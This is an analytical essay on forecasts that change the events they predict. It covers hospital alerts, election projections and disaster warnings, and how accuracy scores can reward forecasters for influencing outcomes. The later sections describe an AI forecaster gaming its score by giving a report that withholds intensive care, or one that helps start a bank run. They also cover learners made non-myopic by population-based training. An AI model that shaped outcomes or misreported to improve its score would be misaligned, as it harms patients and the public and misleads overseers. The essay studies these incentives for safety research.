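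Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, applied this method to the Epic Deterioration Index, using records of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. They counted a patient as having deteriorated if staff called the rapid response team or transferred the patient to intensive care, or if the patient's heart or breathing stopped. They estimated that the alert lowered the risk of deterioration by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate applies only to patients near the alert threshold. It also depends partly on staff decisions, because staff decide whether to call the team or transfer a patient. A nurse who has just examined a patient because of an alert may see no need to call the team, which would lower the count even if the patient's health were no better.

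Another method is to run the alert silently on every ward, then reveal it to staff one group of wards at a time, in random order. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, and researchers revealed it on five more wards every two months. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower, in relative terms, when staff could see the alert. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that patients with a visible alert were also more likely to receive intravenous fluids and a blood test for lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply. Because staff on more wards could see the alert as the trial went on, other changes over time could be mistaken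 for its effect. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, when the pandemic was also changing hospital care.

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a third team ran a randomised trial of an alert based on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A model estimated each patient's risk of death and warned the physician if it was high. Over 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart causes, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients in the control group. The second comparison involves few deaths, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 99%. The trial is still good evidence that warning physicians about a patient's risk of death can lower that risk.

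Faster treatment is probably one way alerts save lives, though the gain in speed can be small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of a sepsis alert at a Thai hospital. With the alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour and the median wait was 46 minutes, compared with 60.1% and 50 minutes without it.

### Accurate alerts that changed nothing

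Some accurate alerts have had no measurable influence. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of hospital warning tools, describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would need intensive care or die. The system sent them to a nurse manager in real time, but the flagged patients fared no better than those in the control group. The forecasts were accurate and arrived in time, so the failure came somewhere between the nurse manager and effective treatment.

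Displays that require no particular response may also change little. In *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, Spaeder, Lee and colleagues studied a screen that showed risk scores in a children's intensive care unit. Cardiac arrests became less common after the unit introduced the screen, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The studies suggest a real effect that varies considerably. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, estimated that alert systems lowered the risk of death by 19%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 29%. It found no clear effect on admissions to intensive care. The review that discusses Verma's study also includes a trial in which a sepsis alert made no material difference. It covers another study in which a system that forecast which patients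 would fall led to an immediate drop in falls, but the drop did not grow further and injuries from falls did not decline.

### Why a successful alert looks inaccurate

Successful treatment can make a model look much less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 30 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 900. The model would then be right about 30% of the patients it flagged, and it would have caught 30 of the 50 who deteriorated. If staff instead treat everyone it flags and prevent 20 of those 30 cases, the model appears to be right about only 10% of flagged patients and to have caught only 10 of the 30 who deteriorated.

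Retraining the model on these records can make the problem worse. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this with data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In one scenario, staff saved some of the patients a model had flagged as likely to die, and the researchers then retrained the model on the altered records. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39% after one round. The new records include patients with dangerous signs who survived because staff treated them, so those signs predict death less reliably.

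A successful model can also distort the data used to build another. In a second scenario, a model for predicting kidney injury was already in use when the researchers built one for predicting deaths, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. These figures come from a simulation and depend on assumptions about how often staff would follow the model and how well the treatment would work, which hospitals seldom know in advance.

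Ordinary medical practice can distort the data in the same way before anyone deploys a model. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives a pneumonia example based on records from Pittsburgh, where patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Doctors considered these patients vulnerable and sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A model trained on the records would forecast a low risk for them, even though their risk is low only with that care.

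### How a harmful forecast can stay accurate

The opposite error is harder to notice because the model still appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) gives an example from cancer care. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours may also respond better to radiotherapy. If doctors withhold radiotherapy because a model forecasts short survival, the patients it would help most go without it.

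An invented example shows what happens to the accuracy measures. Suppose a hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy, and 80% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive for a year. There are 100 patients of each kind. A new model correctly reports these survival rates, and doctors decide to treat only patients whose forecast is above 60%. Without treatment, survival in the fast group drops to 20%, so 30 more patients die within the year.

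The AUC, a common measure of a model's performance, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor received a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It was 0.66 when everyone received treatment and is 0.80 under the new policy. The model ranks patients better now because the policy has widened the survival gap between the groups. A calibration check, which tests whether about half of the patients given a 50% forecast survive, would reveal that something had changed. But if the hospital then updates the forecast for fast tumours to 20%, the model will pass that check too, and patients with those tumours will still go without treatment.

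Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can occur and describe the conditions under which they do, but don't measure how often they occur in hospitals. They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed outcomes, and they conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment. It can still be useful for decisions that aren't meant to change the outcome, since a correct forecast of death can help a family prepare.

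Similar risks arise when doctors use forecasts to decide whether to continue treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that a high forecast risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving care, which can cause the death. The paper that discusses the Pittsburgh records argues that people are less likely to discover such a false alarm than a false reassurance. Somebody will investigate if asthma patients with a low forecast risk start dying, but the hospital may take deaths among patients with a high forecast risk as proof that nothing could have saved them.

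### Voters who already know the result

French broadcasters announce the projected winner of a presidential election at 8 p.m. Paris time, when it is 2 p.m. in Martinique and 8 a.m. in Tahiti. Voters in these and other western overseas territories could once learn the projected winner before they voted. A reform that first applied to the 2007 election moved their voting to Saturday, a day before the mainland votes. Morton and colleagues used this change to estimate the effect of knowing the projection in *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (2015). Knowing it lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points, and those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

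The response took hours at most, and neither the voters nor the broadcasters chose who would receive the information early. But the study covers only a few territories, where turnout may change over time differently than in the rest of France. The reform also moved voting to a Saturday, when some people may find it easier or harder to vote.

The projection had a large effect on overseas turnout but hardly any on the event it forecast. The mainland had already voted, and the overseas territories had too few voters to change the national result except in a very close race. A score based on turnout in Martinique would therefore have shown a large influence, even though the projection had almost none on who won nationally. The projection was useful to voters mainly because it could save them a trip to the polling station, and it gave them little or no help in changing the result.

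Polls published before an election give people more time to react, but their effects are less clear. Nechepurenko, writing about prediction markets, says the evidence on how public forecasts affect voters is mixed and depends on context.

### Drivers warned about tomorrow's air

Officials in the San Francisco Bay Area issue a "Spare the Air" alert when they expect ground-level ozone to exceed a legal limit the next day. Because car exhaust helps form ozone, they use the alert to ask people to drive less. Cutter and Neidell (2009), in *Voluntary information programs and environmental regulation*, compared traffic on days when the forecast was just high enough to trigger an alert with traffic on days when it fell just short. The alerts reduced daily traffic by 2.5% to 3.5%, most during and just after the morning commute.

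People had less than a day to respond, and the study's design makes it unlikely that the weather explains the difference. But the alert combined a forecast with a request, so the study doesn't show how much people would have done after hearing the forecast alone. Less traffic may not reduce ozone by a similar amount, because ozone also depends on sunlight, wind and chemistry, and some exhaust gases destroy it near the road. The study is good evidence that a one-day forecast changed what people did, but much weaker evidence that it changed the pollution it forecast.

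Epidemic forecasts could similarly influence their outcomes if people who expect a wave of infections stay at home. This effect is hard to measure because people usually hear the forecast at the same time as news of rising case numbers, crowded hospitals and new restrictions, so a fall in infections after a frightening forecast doesn't show that the forecast caused it.

### Warnings that can't move their target

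Earthquake warnings are among the shortest-horizon useful forecasts. Hoshiba and colleagues (2011), in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, report that Japan issued its public warning about eight seconds after the first instrument detected the earthquake. People in the Tohoku region, which includes the coast nearest the epicentre, received it more than 15 seconds before strong shaking arrived.

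Richard Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, studied a system that detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in ordinary phones. Among people who received an alert and answered a survey, 85% had felt shaking. The alert arrived before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28%, and after it for 23%, too late to take cover. These figures show how often people had a chance to act, but not how many injuries they avoided, and people who answered the survey may not be typical.

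Tornado warnings provide better evidence of benefit. In the 1990s, the US National Weather Service installed new radar at its forecast offices. Simmons and Sutter (2005), in *WSR-88D Radar, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes before and after it was installed. The share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and the average warning time rose from 5.3 minutes to 9.5. After adjusting for the characteristics of each tornado and its path, they estimated that the new radar was associated with 45% fewer deaths and 40% fewer injuries.

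Other improvements in the same years, such as in news coverage or emergency care, could explain part of the reduction. Still, a few more minutes of warning appear to have saved many lives without affecting the tornadoes themselves.

### The cases side by side

In the table, the window is the period covered by the forecast or, where a study measured results over a longer period, that period.

| Forecast and study | Window | Response | Effect on the outcome | Benefit to the user |
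|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert (Adams and colleagues) | Hospital stay | Staff evaluated 73% of alerts within 3 hours | Effect on sepsis itself unmeasured | Death rate 3.3 points lower after fast confirmation |
| Cardiac arrest alert (Park and colleagues) | 24 hours for the forecast, hospital stay for the results | Staff acted on 48% of alerts within 24 hours | Arrests on the ward 1.06% instead of 2.07% | The same reduction in arrests, and fewer deaths |
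| Deterioration alert (Gallo and colleagues) | Hospital stay | Alert when the score crosses the threshold | Risk of deterioration 10.4 points lower | Fewer emergencies, if the count reflects patients' health |
| Alert about risk of death (*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*) | 90 days | Warning to the physician, then more intensive care | Deaths 3.6% instead of 4.3% | The same reduction in deaths |
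| Alert to a nurse manager (Bailey and colleagues) | Hospital stay | Alert in real time | No difference | No difference |
| Election projection (Morton and colleagues) | Hours | Before local polls closed | Turnout 11 points lower overseas, national result almost unaffected | A saved trip for some voters |
| Ozone alert (Cutter and Neidell) | Next day | By the next morning's commute | Traffic 2.5% to 3.5% lower, effect on ozone uncertain | Time to plan around bad air |
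| Tornado warning (Simmons and Sutter) | Minutes | Average warning of 9.5 minutes with the new radar | None on the tornado | 45% fewer deaths, 40% fewer injuries |
| Earthquake alert (Allen and colleagues) | Seconds to minutes | Alert before shaking for 36% | None on the shaking | A chance to take cover |

The alert about death fits the pattern expected of prevention, since the reduction in deaths was both the benefit to patients and the alert's effect on the outcome it predicted. Tornado warnings are very useful, though they don't influence the tornadoes. The French projection strongly affected turnout but gave voters little help. The alerts to the nurse manager neither helped patients nor changed the outcome. The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim about forecasts used for prevention, but contradicts a general rule that the most useful short-range forecasts are the most influential.

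The measured effects are also much smaller than in the invented intensive care unit, where extra care cut the risk of death by 70 percentage points. In the real hospitals, the largest estimate is about 10 points, and several are between 1 and 5. Most flagged patients would have survived anyway, and treatment can't save all of the others. But these are average effects of forecasts that developers built to be accurate. They don't show how much a forecaster could change outcomes if it chose its reports for that purpose.

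The table can't show how common influence is among short-range forecasts, because these cases are not a random sample of the forecasts people use. Researchers are more likely to study an alert if they expect it to change something, and hospitals with good results have more reason to publish them. Even for sepsis models, most studies don't measure an effect. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts for emergency departments, and only three measured what happened when staff used the alerts with real patients.

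## What an accuracy score rewards when the forecast moves the event

A forecaster that always issued the report with the best expected score could behave very differently from the hospital systems in these studies, even if it ignored everything after the current forecast. The intensive care unit described earlier shows how.

### The best-scoring report in the intensive care unit

In that unit, a forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which lowers the risk of death from 90% to 20% for one type of patient. Let p be the report and q the risk after staff have responded to it. The expected Brier penalty is

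(p − q)² + q (1 − q).

The first term is the report's squared error, and the second is the remaining uncertainty. The forecaster controls both here, because p determines whether q is 0.9 or 0.2.

| Report | Extra care | Risk of death | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
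| Just above 70% | Yes | 20% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

A report of exactly 70% has the lowest expected penalty because it is as close as the forecaster can get to the untreated risk without triggering the care that would lower it. Hudson points out that it also causes the most deaths. Out of 100 such patients, 90 die. A report of 90% would give staff the patient's risk without extra care and reduce the deaths to 20, but its expected penalty is five times as high.

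The report, the missing care and the patient's death all fall within one scoring window, so myopic training leaves the incentive in place. Asking for a self-consistent forecast doesn't help either. Any report up to 70% leaves the risk at 90%, and any higher report lowers it to 20%, so no report matches the risk it produces. The logarithmic score doesn't remove the incentive, since 70% is also the best report under that score.

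Whether the score rewards reports that get these patients extra care depends on where staff set their threshold for giving it. If they gave extra care above 40%, a report just over 40% would carry a penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.34 for the best report that didn't trigger care. By the same comparison, the best-scoring report triggers care if the threshold is below 50% but not if it is higher. If a unit raised its threshold from 45% to 55% because it was short of nurses, a forecaster whose reports had been saving these patients could start giving reports too low to trigger their care.

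The newspaper that forecasts a bank run has a similar problem, although it has three self-consistent forecasts to choose from. Under the Brier score, printing either 10% or 90% gives an average penalty of 0.09. But the best report is 100%, which raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and reduces the average penalty to 0.054. Under the logarithmic score, which has an unlimited penalty for false certainty, the best report is about 97%. Under either score, the newspaper's AI would do best by helping to start the run.

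### When people react gradually

Many reactions are less abrupt than a treatment threshold. Suppose the event's probability is

f(p) = p* + α (p − p*),

where p* is the only self-consistent forecast and α measures influence. If α is 0.2, raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the event's probability by 2. Only the part of the reaction that arrives before scoring counts, so α depends on the scoring window.

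Replacing q with f(p) in the expected penalty and simplifying gives p² + (1 − 2p) f(p), which for this reaction is

(1 − 2α) p² − [2 (1 − α) p* − α] p + (1 − α) p*.

If α is below one half, this curve has a lowest point, where its slope is zero:

p = p* − α (1 − 2p*) / (2 (1 − 2α)).

If p* is 30% and α is 0.2, the best-scoring report is 23.3%. The event then has a probability of 28.7%, so the report understates it by more than 5 points. The squared error adds 0.0028 to the penalty, but the event is also slightly more predictable, which subtracts 0.0055. If α is 0.05, the best-scoring report is 28.9%, which understates the probability by about one point.

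The formula understates the probability of events that are less likely than not and overstates the probability of those that are more likely than not. If it gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%. For p* = 30%, the best-scoring forecast falls to 0% once α reaches 0.375, although the event still has a 19% chance of happening at that point.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) derived the same formula as a special case of a model with audits. Chan also considered a reaction in which extreme forecasts pull the event towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. This reverses the distortion, so the best-scoring reports are less extreme than the original probability. Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed fee and fining it if an audit finds a misreport. But the auditor would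 need to know the true probability, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

A forecaster that ignores its own influence can be more or less accurate than one that exploits it. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) compares the best-scoring forecaster with a naive one that repeats the last observed frequency. If forecasts are self-fulfilling and the system starts in equilibrium, the naive forecaster is exactly right and the best-scoring one is biased, but if forecasts are self-defeating, the naive forecaster has the larger error. In one self-defeating case, the past frequency is 30% and each point added to the forecast lowers the event's probability by 0.2 points (α = −0.2). The naive forecaster reports 30%, and the probability becomes 38%. The best-scoring forecaster reports 38.6%, and the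 probability becomes 36.3%.

Tsoy and colleagues also studied reactions that arrive only after scoring. If the forecaster cares about a single period, its best report is unbiased, because the report can't affect the outcome it is scored on. The bias returns if the forecaster cares about two periods. Suppose the true probability is 30%, α is 0.2, and the second period's score counts 90% as much as the first. The best first report is about 26%, which gives up some accuracy now to make the next outcome slightly easier to predict. A late reaction and a focus on a single period therefore remove the incentive only in combination.

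### Other scoring rules

The distortion does not come from a quirk of the Brier score. Let G(p) be the expected score for reporting p when p is the true probability. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q is G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). In other words, it lies on the straight line that touches the curve of G at p. If q is replaced by f(p), the best report between 0 and 1 must satisfy

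|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point (f′(p) = 0) or if G is flat there, which for the Brier score happens only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. They also show that for every strictly proper rule, some weak reactions have just one self-consistent forecast, but another report scores better than it.

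The equation also limits the error. For the Brier score, the right side equals the influence f′(p) times the distance of the report from 50%. If changing the report by 10 points never changes the event's probability by more than 1 point, the best-scoring report can be off by at most 5 points. Designers therefore have a reason to reduce influence even if they can't eliminate it. The limit doesn't apply to the intensive care unit, where the risk jumps at the threshold and the best-scoring report is 20 points off.

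For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as the designer likes, provided they know how strong the influence can be. If G′(p) is e^(Kp), for example, the last factor in the equation is 1/K everywhere, so a large K leaves little error. But a large K also makes the stakes very uneven. Keeping the error within 1 point when α is 0.2 requires K = 20, and then a small misreport at 75% is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misreport at 25%. A model trained with this rule might learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially.

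These rules also favour one end of the scale. Under the rule above, the bank forecaster would score best by reporting a figure near 90%, because a higher self-consistent forecast earns a higher score. A mirror image of the rule would favour the forecast near 10%, so the designer would have to decide in advance which outcome is better. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. The smallest limit on the error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the influence.

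Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters that maximised the Brier score to see how large the errors might be. With two outcomes, they found fairly large errors in some cases where the forecast had little influence. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average error was 0.10 and the median 0.076, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones. They conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in this setting. Because the reactions were random matrices, these figures are weak evidence of how often real readers would produce such errors.

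In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) extend the negative results to conditional forecasts, which state what would happen if people took a given action. They also propose scoring only the squared error and leaving out the uncertainty term. The squared error can't be observed directly, because each outcome is either 0 or 1, but it can be estimated from several events with the same forecast. Suppose 100 patients each receive a 30% forecast of death, and 40 of them die. The squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.01, and subtracting 0.0024 for chance variation gives an estimated squared error of 0.0076.

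When reactions are gradual, this removes the distortion, because the self-consistent forecast has no error and therefore scores best. But Boeken and colleagues assume that a correct forecast exists, and in the intensive care unit none does. There, the squared error alone is 0.04 at 70% and 0.25 just above it, so the best-scoring report still leads the unit to withhold care. For the bank, all three self-consistent forecasts would score equally well, so the forecaster would have no reason to avoid the one that nearly guarantees a run. The estimate also needs at least two events, and a bank run is only one.

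### What ordinary training does

All these results describe a forecaster that knows how people will react and picks the report with the best expected score. Developers usually produce forecasters differently, through *supervised learning*, in which an algorithm compares a model's forecasts with recorded outcomes and makes small changes to the model that would have reduced the penalty. This method, called *gradient descent*, treats each outcome as fixed, even if a different report would have changed it.

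Because of this, training on live outcomes tends to lead to a self-consistent forecast instead of the best-scoring one. In the gradual reaction example, with p* = 30% and α = 0.2, if the model starts by reporting 50%, the event happens 34% of the time, so training pulls the report towards 34%. At that report the event happens 30.8% of the time, and the process continues until the report settles at 30%, not at the best-scoring forecast of 23.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training procedures of this kind reach self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

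If there are several such forecasts, the one that training reaches depends on where the forecaster starts. A bank forecaster that starts at 50% ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends up at 90%. Training doesn't systematically favour the more predictable outcome.

In the intensive care unit, this kind of training never settles. When forecasts are below 70%, patients don't receive extra care, and so many die that training raises the forecasts. Once forecasts pass 70%, patients do receive extra care, and so many survive that training lowers the forecasts again. If each step is small, the two effects balance when about 29% of patients receive extra care. About 70% of all patients then die, which matches the forecasts. A hospital that checked whether 70% of patients with forecasts near 70% had died would find the model well calibrated, although extra care for everyone would have reduced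 the death rate to 20%.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned more. If users react to an answer before the reward arrives, their reaction is part of what the training reinforces, and the algorithm needs no information about what caused it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model with the negative Brier score as its reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, covers FutureWorld, a system in which a model forecasts open events and is rewarded once they resolve. If people acted on forecasts during such training, the reward would partly reflect what they did.

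The training method affects how much a forecast is rewarded for making its outcome more predictable. GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods the survey lists for training forecasters, samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If users see only one of the answers but all are scored against the same outcome, a more predictable outcome helps the whole group, so the answer users saw gains little advantage over the others.

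Trial and error would also be slow to find a small influence. With α at 0.2, the best-scoring report of 23.3% beats the honest 30% by only 0.0027 per forecast. Outcomes vary so much by chance that someone comparing the two reports would need roughly 50,000 scored forecasts of each before the gap reached twice its standard error. With α at 0.05, they would need about 23 million. In the intensive care unit, a few patients would be enough. Blind trial and error is therefore most likely to find the cases where influence is large, which are also the cases where it does the most harm.

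### How a forecaster could come to use its influence

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if no one designed the training to reward it. Two were mentioned earlier, a search for high-scoring reports, which developers might build in or the model might learn, and selection among models. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise in an unwanted way once its forecasts start to affect events, or developers might build powerful models without using gradients.

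Selecting models by score can favor a less useful forecaster even if none of the models accounts for how its forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose a hospital tries two forecasters for a year each and keeps the one with the lower average penalty. For the patients described above, one reports 90% and the other, through some flaw in its training, reports 70%. Most of these patients survive under the first forecaster, which has a penalty of 0.65. The second has a penalty of 0.13, so the hospital will keep it if it looks only at the scores for these patients.

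Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection could make learners act on an incentive that had little effect under plain training. In their first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can give up some accuracy now to make the next round easier. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, learners often guessed above 0.5, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

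In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round, so they should have defected every time. They did with plain training, but often cooperated with population-based training. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in three of five runs, without any selection among learners. Since a learner usually repeats its last move, cooperating tends to coincide with the benefit of having cooperated the round before, and the algorithm attributes that benefit to the current move.

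A third experiment simulated a news recommender whose choices affect what users like and whether they keep using the service. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster, but it also produced larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in who used the service. These extra changes appeared only in learners that were right more than 60% of the time. To prevent such effects, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the first two tests but not in the recommender.

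The models in these experiments were very small. In the first two tests, the benefit always arrived one round after the action that caused it, so the tests measured whether supposedly myopic learners were really myopic. In the intensive care unit, the benefit arrives in the same round, so even a learner that passed both tests perfectly would receive it. Krueger and colleagues show that changing the training method can bring out an incentive that had no visible effect before, but they don't measure how forecasters behave when they can influence outcomes within the scoring window. Hudson's experiments, also in a toy environment, come closer to measuring this because they include models that had learned to manipulate before zero-sum scoring removed the behavior.

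### Reporting a belief or maximising a score

Whether a more capable forecaster would exploit its influence depends partly on what training produces. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, a post about how AI systems could come to care about later episodes, one commenter argues that training yields a system that repeats the kinds of behaviour that earned rewards in the past, rather than one that works out how to get the most reward. Another replies that systems that plan ahead will outperform those that only repeat, so training will tend to favour planners. If the first commenter is right, a forecaster trained where its reports had no influence would probably keep stating its best estimate. A planner that had come to value its score would find the 70% report by doing the calculation in the table, without trying it on any patient.

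Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing what to predict, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. A forecaster that reports 70% in the intensive care unit can be completely myopic and still be consequence-aware. Rubi and Johannes consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and don't know how to train for it.

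Honesty alone doesn't settle what the forecaster should report either, because in the intensive care unit its belief about whether the patient will die depends on what it reports. It can honestly say that the risk is 90% without extra care, or 20% with it. But if it is asked only how likely the patient is to die, every answer becomes false as soon as staff respond to it. Designers who want an honest forecaster therefore have to specify which risk they are asking about.

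There seems to be little direct evidence on how language models behave in this situation. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) gave three of them (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) increasing amounts of information about the theory that market forecasts and prices influence each other, and asked them to forecast past episodes such as the dot-com bubble. No forecast could move those past prices, so the study can't show whether a model would try to move them. A more direct test would be to give a model the staff's rule, both risks and the scoring method, and check whether it answers 70%. This would mainly show whether the model can find the best-scoring report when given everything it needs, and a model might still not look for one in ordinary use.

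## What a shorter scoring window removes, and what it costs

The 70% report scores best in the intensive care unit because the staff's response can change whether the patient dies before the forecast is scored. A designer could try to avoid this by scoring the forecast before extra care has time to work. Whether the forecast would still be useful depends on when patients die, so the example needs to include times of death as well as risks.

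### Scoring the patient after four hours

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose that a patient without extra care faces the same risk of death in every hour, about 4.7%, which amounts to 90% over 48 hours. The risk of dying within t hours is then

1 − 0.1^(t/48).

Extra care takes four hours to start working, then cuts the hourly risk of death to less than 0.1%. With this care, 20% of patients die within 48 hours, most of them (17.5% of all patients) before it takes effect.

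Staff also have to convert their 70% trigger to the shorter window. If a patient's hourly risk is constant and R is the 48-hour risk, the four-hour risk is 1 − (1 − R)^(1/12). A 48-hour risk of 70% therefore corresponds to a four-hour risk of about 9.5%, so staff who see only four-hour forecasts should give extra care above that figure. The table applies the same conversion to other windows and gives the report with the lowest expected Brier penalty.

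| Score settled after | Deaths without extra care | Deaths with extra care | Gap | Trigger | Best-scoring report | Extra care given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 points | 9.5% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 12 hours | 43.8% | 17.9% | 26 points | 26.0% | Just above 26.0% | Yes |
| 24 hours | 68.4% | 18.6% | 50 points | 45.2% | Just above 45.2% | Yes |
| 48 hours | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 70% | 70% | No |

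No report can change how many patients die in the first four hours, so a forecaster scored at that point does best by honestly reporting 17.5%. That is above the trigger, so staff give extra care, and 20 out of 100 patients die instead of 90. In this case, the shorter window stops the forecast from influencing its own score without making it less useful.

The report still changes the number of deaths over 48 hours by 70 points, but the forecaster no longer gains or loses anything from that. Staff use the four-hour forecast only as a sign of later deaths, which they can still prevent.

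At 12 and 24 hours, the report still has a lot of influence on the scored outcome. But the score happens to reward reports that get the patient extra care, because care makes the outcome easier to predict. Over 24 hours, a treated patient has a 19% risk of death, which leaves less uncertainty than the untreated patient's 68%. The best-scoring report still overstates the treated patient's risk by about 27 points. For windows longer than about 28 hours, the score rewards withholding care again. If the staff's threshold for extra care were a 48-hour risk of 80% instead of 70%, even the 24-hour score would reward withholding it. Shortening the window partway reduces the influence, but a designer would have to know the staff's rule and the patient's risks to tell whether the remaining incentive was harmful.

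### When early deaths reveal later risk

The four-hour forecast works for this patient because the first four hours are as risky as any others. Suppose another patient is in no danger for 20 hours and then faces a constant hourly risk that brings the total to 90% by hour 48. A perfectly accurate four-hour forecast would be 0% both for the second patient and for someone who is recovering well, so it would give staff no reason to treat them differently.

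To cover the second patient's danger, the scoring window would have to run past hour 20. Extra care ordered at the start would have been working for 16 hours by then, so the score would include its effect. The unit could instead ask for a new four-hour forecast at hour 20. An honest forecast would put the risk of death at 28%, and staff would respond, but 28 out of 100 such patients would die before the extra care took effect.

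The opposite mistake is possible too. A patient just out of surgery might have a 17.5% risk of death over the first four hours and almost none afterwards. The forecaster would report the same figure as for the patient with constant risk, and staff would order extra care that began working only after the danger had passed.

A short window therefore keeps a forecast useful only if people can work out the later risk from the early one. Medical researchers rely on a similar link when they use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a later result. In the intensive care unit, the forecaster may well be able to tell these three patients apart, but it can't report the difference when answering a question about the next four hours, and training on the answers doesn't reward it for learning the difference.

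### An extrapolation that no score checks

Staff who read 17.5% as a sign of a 90% risk rely on a conversion that the hospital can't check with the four-hour score. It can't check the conversion with its new records either because, as with the Pittsburgh asthma patients, they show the risk with treatment. The hospital would need records of untreated patients, either from before it began using the forecasts or from patients whom staff left untreated, perhaps for medical reasons.

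The unit could also ask the forecaster for a 48-hour forecast but score only its four-hour forecasts. Training would then correct errors in the four-hour forecasts but not in the 48-hour ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar concern about language models trained on text in the order people wrote it. Unless the data has large gaps, such a model is trained to predict only over very short intervals, which makes it less likely to predict well over long ones without further work.

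Evidence from human forecasters suggests that short-range scores are a poor guide to which long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The 169 participants were experts in these subjects or *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute compared their accuracy on the questions that had resolved with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero.

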